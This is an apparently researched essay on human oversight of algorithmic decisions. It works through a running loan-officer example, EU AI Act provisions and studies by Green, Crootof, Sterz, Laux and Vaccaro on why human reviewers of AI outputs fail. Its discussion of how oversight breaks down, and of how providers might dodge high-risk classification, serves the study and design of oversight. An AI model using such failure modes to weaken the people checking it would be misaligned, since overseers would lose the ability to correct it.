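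Chiodo and colleagues do not always keep to their own definition. In their view, the bank's staff in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case seemed to be in an endpoint action set-up but "slipped back" to trivial monitoring by deferring to the score. Under the formal definition, however, a query is real if different answers would lead to different outputs, even if the person always gives the same answer. The claim that the staff slipped back therefore depends on how people behaved as well as how the process was built. If behaviour can move a process from one category to another, the structure alone does not determine the effect.

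### More questions and more ways to fail

Chiodo and colleagues propose involved interaction as a remedy for this kind of deference. The lender's software might ask staff whether an applicant's postcode is relevant to the score, or what information could make up for a missing credit history. Staff can't answer these questions just by approving the score, but they can give stock answers, and someone who answers the same question forty times a day will probably develop one.

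The authors recognise this problem and warn that long exchanges in involved interaction can cause fatigue and stress, and that biases can build up over several answers. A high number of exchanges can also hide superficial engagement, because many small contributions may change the final output little.

In a hypothetical case, an officer has five hours for forty files, or seven and a half minutes per file. The officer can spend all of that time on one question from the software, but only 45 seconds on each if it asks ten. The extra questions help only if ten brief answers improve the decision more than one considered answer would, and the formal model leaves that open.

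Fatigue is one item in a longer list of failures that Chiodo and colleagues sort into five types:

- The machine may fail, for example by producing biased outputs or receiving inputs that nobody expected.
- The process or workflow may fail, because the person has too little power or too little time to react.
- The interface between person and machine may fail, through incomprehensible outputs or poor training.
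- The person may fail, through automation bias, tiredness or a lack of courage.
- Outside circumstances may cause a failure, such as unreasonable laws or pressure from an employer.

The list came from ethics consultations that one of the authors gave to more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which the team then compared with published research. Developers at these firms understood technical faults well but tended to dismiss everything else as "human error". The authors think that different set-ups make different failures more likely. Someone who can only stop a process is especially prone to inattention, while endpoint action depends mostly on a single moment, so a confusing screen can ruin the person's only contribution.

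They illustrate trivial monitoring with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in March 2018. The safety driver could brake or take the wheel at any time, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car's software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the person wrongly. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. In Baum and Laux's terms, this was synchronous monitoring, the only timing that lets a person on the loop change the individual outcome. In practice the driver could have done so only by watching the road without any prompting. (A driver who can steer also seems able to do more than stop the process, so trivial monitoring is a slightly odd label for this case.)

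Endpoint action can go wrong even when the machine is right. In April 2025, an AI scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for a further check, but staff did not scan them with a metal-detecting wand, and they got in with firearms. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired, or may have stopped trusting a scanner that kept raising false alarms. A better-rested team with a more reliable scanner might have stopped the men at the same point.

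These incidents were chosen because they were failures, so they show how a set-up can break down but not how often it does. Neither paper measures outcomes. Testing whether the stage matters as much as proponents of this view claim would require putting comparable people into different set-ups and counting the errors they corrected and the errors they introduced.

### Whether the law looks only at the last stage

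Chiodo and colleagues argue that UK and EU law concentrates on what people do very late in a process. They quote the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, who wrote that substantial human intervention at earlier stages "appears to be irrelevant". On their reading, Article 22 of the GDPR treats a process with only trivial human monitoring as solely automated, but a company can avoid the article by having a person act at the end. Guidance from the UK's data protection authority also focuses on this late stage, since it says a person should weigh up and interpret an output before applying it. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to recommend involved interaction instead.

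This view is largely right about the test for a "solely" automated decision, but it goes too far if it covers the law as a whole. The Dutch regulator's conditions for automated risk selection also cover what public bodies do about discrimination beforehand. In SCHUFA, the court focused on a score that another company had calculated earlier rather than on the bank's final choice. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale have analysed this problem for decisions with several stages.

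The AI Act goes further and makes the order of human and machine work part of a legal test. Its Annex III lists AI uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as human oversight under Article 14. A provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, cannot avoid this category just by adding a human. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a person's involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

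Article 6(3) nevertheless lets some systems out. The official online text, the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- (a) Its intended use is a "narrow procedural task".
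- (b) Its purpose is to improve the result of a human activity that someone has already completed.
- (c) Its purpose is to detect patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, and the provider does not mean it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

Conditions (b) and (c) require the person to have finished before the machine starts. Under condition (b), the European Commission would allow software that makes a decision clearer or flags contradictions in it, but not software that offers a substantially different answer. Condition (c) permits a larger role, in which a program may compare a completed assessment with past ones and point out a discrepancy. A person may then change the result after reviewing the original evidence again.

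Condition (d) concerns work that comes before the assessment, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. But if the system recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case, the Commission does not regard its work as preparatory, even if it comes first. Condition (a) depends less on order, because a narrow procedural task can also take place during the assessment. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders would qualify, but ranking them or labelling some as "less useful" would not.

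In exam marking, the order in which the teacher and the program act can change the program's legal category. A program that marks an exam and sends the grade to a teacher for confirmation evaluates what the pupil has learned, which is a high-risk use. If the teacher marks the exam first and a program then checks the grading for anomalies, condition (c) may exempt the program. The Act's recitals give this second program as an example.

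A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, reliability or economic situation. The bank's credit model profiles applicants in this sense, so the bank could not claim the exemption even if it described the score as preparation for the officer's decision.

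A system can profile people other than those who receive the decision. The Commission describes a program that looks for deviations in a company's recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The program might otherwise meet condition (c), but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

Providers also cannot avoid the category by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would assess the parts as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision. These interpretations may still change, since the Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that it extended the consultation to 23 July. Sixteen arbitral institutions objected that the draft could impose duties on the wrong actors.

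The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system before selling it or putting it into use. Market surveillance authorities can later disagree, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The classification depends on the intended use, so the legally relevant order is the one in which the provider planned for the person and the system to act. A teacher who reads the anomaly report before deciding on a difficult paper reverses that order, and the provider may never learn that this happened.

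## The view that the person and their role determine the effect

Suppose the bank has decided that someone will review every refusal before it goes out and will be able to grant the loan instead. It still has to choose that person. It could appoint an analyst who knows how sole traders keep their accounts and tell them to look for the model's mistakes. It could appoint a customer adviser to word the refusals kindly, or a junior clerk whom the compliance department wants in place before the regulator's next visit. Any of them would open the electrician's file at the same moment and with the same powers. The analyst would probably notice an income figure that makes no sense for a working electrician. The adviser might not look for such an error, and the clerk might not recognise it.

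On this view, the same intervention at the same moment has different effects depending on who makes it and why that person is there. Skill alone is not enough, because a good analyst may stop looking for mistakes if the manager only rewards fast replies.

### Nine reasons for adding a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely explain what the human should achieve, and they identify nine possible roles. Wagner and colleagues later used the same title for their paper.

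| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the result | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them on religious grounds |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls after the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | An official explains why a prisoner will not get parole |
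| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | A judge passes sentence even though software might predict reoffending better |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | A physician has the final say over a program's recommendation and bears responsibility for it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | An employee's presence ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
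| Warm body | Keep a job | A driver stays in a truck that drives itself |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result |

Reviewers do three kinds of corrective work. They may tailor a generally sound estimate to one person, as the doctor in the table does for a patient. They may also correct plain mistakes or counteract a bias, as when officials check matches from facial recognition software that is less accurate for Black women than for White men.

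Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect, and reviewers who let through that many false accusations were not doing the job well. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

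Each role requires different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to know how the machine reached its output but, according to Crootof and colleagues, does not need the power to change it. If an organisation only wants someone to blame, that person can be powerless. Scholars call such a person a "moral crumple zone".

A person placed to serve one role may therefore fail at another. Crootof and colleagues mention a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk may be a good interface but can't correct errors. Similarly, the bank's customer adviser might give the electrician a clear and truthful account of a refusal that a better-placed colleague would have reversed.

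People may also misdescribe a role. A profession that fears for its jobs has good reason to argue that its members catch the machine's errors. The argument may be true, but Crootof and colleagues warn that it obscures another possible remedy, demanding a more accurate machine. They would rather have the wish to protect jobs stated openly, so that people could debate its drawbacks. A law that protects doctors' jobs could, for example, leave more patients injured than if the software did the work.

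Many of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy. A judge may be there so that a defendant isn't sentenced by a machine, and another person's job may be to slow down trading. A study that counted only corrected decisions would find no gain from the judge and probably a loss from the person slowing down trading. The role also limits when a person can usefully intervene. An explanation can still be useful a week after a refusal, but a pilot has to take over while there is still time to pull out of a dive.

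### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers who worry about a machine's weaknesses may add a human whose strengths make up for them. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better in air traffic control, assigning repetitive work to machines and improvising to people. This way of dividing work became known as MABA-MABA, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Crootof and colleagues call it a trap because the strengths of people and machines do not simply add up. Working with a machine changes what a person does and how well they do it. People lose practice at the task, and they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which they do badly. They can slow down a fast machine, or a rigid machine can prevent them from using their judgment.

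In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten of its sailors died. The captain had stopped trusting a new navigation system that kept making errors, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

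The collision is evidence against the view that choosing the right person is enough. The captain had authority over the ship and a sensible reason to distrust the machine, but a less sceptical officer might have left the system in its normal mode and kept the safeguards. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine together, including the screens, the training and the organisation around them.

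### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Crootof and colleagues ask what the person is for. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume one purpose, reducing risk, and ask what someone needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
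- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may be unable to, and so may someone whose task is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of others.

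Gaube and colleagues' requirements of understanding and control roughly cover the first two conditions. The last two concern the person's state of mind, and Sterz and colleagues show why intentions need a separate condition. A racist overseeing a university admissions system could have full power over it, understand it perfectly and be alert, and use all of this to mark down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

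In their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, though they caution that legal responsibility may work differently. An overseer is therefore effective exactly when he or she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They do not list competence as a separate condition, because it only makes a person more likely to meet the others.

Good people can acquire unfitting intentions from their jobs. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also make sure that the selection software is fair. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. The bank's loan officer would face a similar conflict if their bonus depended on how few borrowers defaulted.

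Whether a person can meet the four conditions depends partly on timing. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who gets only a few seconds to react may not learn enough to choose well, and that an override button available for a split second may give no real power. In the Uber test car, the warning came so late that a more skilled safety driver could hardly have used it. The four conditions therefore do not show that the person matters more than the timing.

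Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, but deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That makes the conditions better suited to finding out what went wrong than to certifying an overseer in advance. A bank can test whether an officer can read a tax return, but intentions are harder to certify, because an officer who doesn't care about wrongful refusals is unlikely to say so in an interview.

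### Checking the overseers

If organisations cannot reliably pick out good overseers, they can arrange the work so that bad ones do less harm. Laux (2023) took this approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, three years before his paper with Baum. He borrowed the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, so citizens risk less by trusting it.

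Laux distinguishes between first-degree overseers, who can influence the original decision, and second-degree overseers, who can only correct it later. The loan officer belongs to the first group, and an auditor or complaints handler to the second. A system can have both. At Meta, human moderators review some posts on Facebook and Instagram, and people can appeal to an Oversight Board. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

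Both kinds of overseer may lack skill or have bad incentives. Laux infers from experiments that untrained overseers may defer too readily to the machine, while experts may trust their own judgment too much. Officers may be tired, bored or short of time. Auditors who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient with the company they audit.

He proposes six principles:

- Justification: an organisation should show, with tests where possible, that its overseers can do the job.
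- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they do not grow too close to the companies they check.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, because one of them may be biased or corrupt.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body should accumulate too much power, and other bodies should be able to check it.
- Justiciability and accountability: the people affected should be able to appeal or go to court.
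- Transparency: organisations should disclose how their oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

To apply the first principle, the bank might slip some files with known errors into the officer's pile and count how many the officer finds. Under the fifth, the electrician could appeal to someone outside the lending department.

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors every few years, for example, removes the experience that made their audits useful. Laux expects each principle to improve the incentives of the overseers it covers, but he is less certain about the effect on their skill, which rotation might reduce. His assessment is theoretical and mainly concerns public bodies. His approach also raises the question of who checks the second-degree overseers. He suggests that several bodies of similar technical ability could check one another, perhaps in competition, which a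 large state could afford more easily than a small bank.

### What, when and by whom under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires many of the same things. In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) examined the Commission's original proposal by asking who must oversee what, and when. Her questions apply equally well to the adopted Act, which differs from the proposal in some respects.

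The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, including those that only advise a human decision-maker, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4), a system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system.

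Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to override and stop the system match causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding match epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little equivalent, since the law deals with what people do. The paragraph covers automation bias but no other psychological problem, such as exhaustion, and it doesn't cover the system's input. If the electrician entered one month's takings as her yearly income, an officer could interpret her score correctly and know how to override it, but never look at the income figure that made it wrong.

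Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Before selling the system, the provider must identify suitable oversight measures and build them in where feasible. The European Parliament had wanted the article to require that thorough investigations be possible after an incident, but the adopted paragraph mentions only the period of use.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act also does not specify how long oversight should last. American railway rules are more specific. According to Crootof and colleagues, they require designers of certain train control systems to keep the operator in the loop for at least thirty minutes at a time and to give adequate warning before the operator has to act.

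Among the AI Act's rules on human oversight, those on who carries it out have changed most since the 2021 draft. Enqvist warned against trusting providers too much to set up oversight. Crootof and colleagues used the draft as an "anti-example" because the organisation using a system only had to follow the provider's instructions, with no duty to train the overseer or arrange shifts that would keep them alert. Article 26(2) of the adopted Act now requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

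That answers part of the criticism, because a bank that gave the job to an untrained clerk with no authority would break the rule even if the provider's manual allowed it. But the article specifies no qualification or rank. Corrêa and colleagues still find the division of duties between providers and deployers unsatisfactory, and they find no provisions on oversight at the level of the organisation. "Support" could be interpreted to include a manageable number of files per day, but a bank and an overworked officer might disagree about that.

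It will also be hard to prove that anyone has broken these rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists, cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that the officer attended a course and has an override button, but would need something closer to an experiment to find out whether the officer would have noticed the electrician's misplaced figure.

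None of this binds the bank until the postponed date of 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU product safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

### Two reviewers or one expert

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

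Laux criticised the version in the proposal for not explaining why two people are better than one. He could make sense of the rule as a protection against bad incentives, since a corrupt or careless reviewer would need the other to agree. If the aim was better judgment, he thought the rule should have added a third person, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgments.

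Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and that reviewers err independently. If two reviewers must both confirm a match, only 4% of false matches get through, but the share of true matches rejected rises to almost 10%. Three reviewers deciding by majority would let through about 10% of false matches and reject less than 1% of true ones. The two-person rule is therefore a good choice if acting against the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one, even though it doesn't make the reviewers better judges overall. The benefit depends on the reviewers deciding separately. If the second reviewer sees that a respected colleague has already confirmed the match, their errors will probably no longer be independent.

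Rules in many American states specify a profession instead of a number. To limit opioid abuse, they require physicians and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before prescribing or dispensing controlled drugs. Appriss, the company behind it, insists that its score should not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who overrules the score by prescribing for a patient rated as high-risk may face prosecution. Researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs.

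The doctor may know the patient, can sign the prescription, and seems better placed than anyone else in the process to recognise a cancer patient whom the software has misjudged. But doctors can be prosecuted for prescribing when they shouldn't, and are unlikely to go to prison for turning away someone in pain, so even an expert may be afraid to use their knowledge. Adding a second doctor who faced the same threat would probably not help. In the biometric case, by contrast, the extra person makes the harmful step harder to take.

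### Judges who oversee their own tools

Judges look like ideal overseers because they have legal training, authority and secure jobs, and are used to giving reasons. A court that must comply with Article 26(2) could assign oversight of a decision support system to the judges who use it. They would review each output and decide whether to follow it.

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases in this arrangement. Banks concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone and proposes another way of involving judges in oversight. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues that judges should not carry the responsibility alone, since they may lack full control over such systems. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that deal with both the systems' design and the review of their results.

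The four conditions help to explain the difficulty. A judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending can disregard it in that case but cannot retrain the model. If the model slightly overstates the risk for one group of defendants, the judge cannot detect this from a single case, and may never notice it from a few dozen scores a year. The judge's intentions are fitting for a judge, whose duty is to decide the case in hand. Looking for patterns across thousands of other people's cases is a different job, and would take time away from the defendant.

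An oversight body could look for those patterns, though it would know less about each defendant. It would also have unusual power, because a change to the model could influence sentences in every courtroom that uses it. If a justice ministry appointed the body's members, the government might gain an indirect way to influence judges. The choice of members and Laux's principle of limiting what any one institution can do would therefore matter a great deal.

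## The view that reviewing individual cases does not work reliably

Some researchers think that people who check a machine's outputs one at a time usually cannot tell the good ones from the bad ones, whatever their profession or powers. If they are right, a rule requiring an officer to look at every refusal gives the electrician little protection and may make the bank more comfortable with a poor model.

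Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism does not cover the people who design a system or audit its overall results.

### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in public bodies. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American tools that estimate risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion and may depart from the algorithm. The other seven, including the European guidelines on Article 22,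 require "meaningful" human involvement.

He then compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because courts and welfare agencies usually have a person make the final decision. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as really were. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

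Green argues that "meaningful" involvement works little better. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm can make them trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. A score can also change what people think a decision is about. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A loan officer might similarly read the electrician's contract for a year's work but give it too little weight because the screen shows only her chance of default.

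Green also points out that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to check it. He argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

### An experiment with adjustable predictions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether the power to intervene improves results. Their 292 participants, over half of them students at ETH Zurich, estimated how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject. Each participant handled 20 profiles and, before each set of five, chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had picked human estimates that matched the model's to within two percentiles, and told participants that both sources were equally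 accurate on average.

For 108 randomly chosen participants, the estimate they received was final. The other 184 could change it, and knew there was a 40% chance they would get the source they had not chosen. Participants who could not change the estimates chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could chose it about 73% of the time. But being able to change the estimates also made the results slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 when participants could not change them.

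Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not just approving whatever they saw, but they had trouble knowing which ones to change. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of the estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller.

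A difference of 0.6 percentiles in accuracy would matter little in practice. The pattern in the corrections is more worrying, but it has a fairly innocent explanation. Participants saw only the facts that the model had used. When the model's prediction was far off, the pupil was probably unusual in some way that the profile did not show, so nobody could have recognised the error from the screen. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers with no extra information, such as an officer who sees only the score and the application form, but weaker evidence about an officer who has also seen the electrician's contract. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and extra information could change the result, although they suspect that experts might do worse by relying less on good recommendations.

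### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

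The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. If the law requires a person to decide, the alternative is a person without the software, and the combination usually does better. If the organisation could lawfully let the model decide alone, a reviewer is worth adding only if the result improves on the model's. Adding people made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but the combination did better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46).

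In one set of experiments in the analysis, the same design produced very different results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the loan officer does.

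These results support Green where an algorithm clearly outperforms the staff who check it, but the bird experiment shows that review does not always fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

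Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone studied the question again in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory, and the studies may have differed in other ways.

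AI agents carried out the 2026 review, from searching for papers to extracting results, and the human authors checked only small samples of the agents' work. The review also excluded simple predictive models. A credit score like the bank's is closer to the systems in the 2024 analysis, so the 2026 figures should count for less in the electrician's case.

### How review can protect a bad system

Green also objects that requiring human review can lead people to accept a system that nobody should be using. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a man named Loomis, in which the trial court had used COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Supreme Court allowed judges to consult such scores if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed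 the same one without the score.

Green finds this reasoning contradictory. The software can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. A court could reply that a score is useful for confirming what a judge already thinks, but it could not then also praise the software for producing better sentences.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but objects that blaming them draws attention away from the people who chose the system. He also argues that better review would not solve every problem, because a tool that police use for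 unjust surveillance remains unjust even when its matches are correct.

Sele and Chugunova's results suggest how this false reassurance might arise. Participants who could change the estimates were more confident in them than those who could not (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although their estimates were slightly less accurate. A bank's managers might also be more confident in a model once they know that an officer can overrule it.

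### Proof before use

Green would replace the general faith in reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a public agency adopted an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. He thinks some uses should be ruled out immediately, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the roles of people and algorithms would depend on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An agency could largely automate a decision that needs little judgment if it had a trustworthy algorithm. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed a benefit.

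The agency would also have to test people and software together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the staff who would do the job. The agency could use the algorithm only if the tests showed that the staff could perform the oversight and that the algorithm improved their decisions. After adopting it, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

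The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The proposal would mainly shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that reviewers are failing, to the agency, which would have to show that they will not fail.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies a similar principle to companies that want to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Under its method, companies measure the success rate of human review before deployment, or at least state it openly as an assumption.

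### Strategic and practical decision-makers

Green's proposal gives people a large part in automated decisions, but the decisive intervention comes earlier and from more senior people. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a strategic decision-maker, who introduces the system and sets its goals, and a practical decision-maker, who handles the cases. In a public employment service, the first might be a minister who wants to reduce unemployment, and the second a caseworker who decides whether a particular job seeker gets a training course.

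Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that strategic decision-makers lose control of the results if caseworkers can depart from the algorithm as they like. To see how little freedom this takes, they ran a simulation using a standard dataset of 506 housing areas around Boston. Their models had to predict house values while meeting two fairness goals, and a strategic decision-maker chose how much weight each goal received. When a simulated caseworker could change just 1% of the decisions, or about five, many different weightings could lead to the same decisions, so a few overrides could turn the results of one policy into those of another.

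In another simulation, local decision-makers corrected some outputs to match the true answers. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but both fairness measures worsened. Random guessing would have been roughly as accurate, since about half of the areas counted as high-value. The simulation shows that the conflict can arise, but gives little indication of its likely size in a real employment office.

For example, a bank's risk manager might decide to accept slightly more risk from self-employed applicants because the bank wants more of them as customers. If loan officers remember a few bad debts and keep refusing these applicants, they can defend each refusal, but the refusals together will undo the policy.

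Green mainly fears that reviewers will fail to correct a bad system. Tschiatschek and colleagues show how reviewers can also disrupt a system that is doing what its owner wants. Both think the organisation should decide what reviewers are for before any cases arrive. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling caseworkers which goals to serve, showing them statistics on everyone's decisions so far, and investigating the reasons when someone often departs from the algorithm.

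The value of that advice depends on the goals. If a minister chose a policy that treated some job seekers unfairly, those job seekers' best protection might be a caseworker who quietly ignored the recommendations. Green's requirement for public approval partly addresses this problem, but voters can also approve unfair policies.

### The applicant whom the tests miss

Tests of a system's overall results can miss an unusual applicant. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has a signed contract that guarantees a year's income, and the application form has no place for it. A test with 500 random files would have about a 61% chance of including no such applicant. Even if the model wrongly refused every applicant with such a contract, its overall error rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. An officer who read the contract could correct the mistake in a few minutes.

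Green writes that algorithms cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances, and that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. He would therefore leave such decisions mainly to people. He doubts whether people can still exercise that judgment after seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

The bank could avoid some of this difficulty by asking every applicant about income that the form does not cover, and sending those who have some to an officer before the model produces a score. The officer would then add information that the model lacked, instead of guessing where it had gone wrong. But this works only for the kinds of unusual case that the bank thought to ask about.

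### The difficulty of testing oversight

Demanding proof is reasonable only if organisations can produce it. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a proper test as one that could have overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and replace bad decisions with good ones. Such a test requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies. Results from one setting may not apply in another, and nobody has established how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

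Measuring even one loan officer's error rate can require many files. Suppose the officer wrongly changes about 3% of the model's correct outputs. To measure that rate to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 1,100 files on which the model was right. At forty files a day, the officer would need more than five weeks to review them. The precision matters because, in the earlier example with 900 correct outputs, each extra percentage point means the officer wrongly changes nine more correct outputs.

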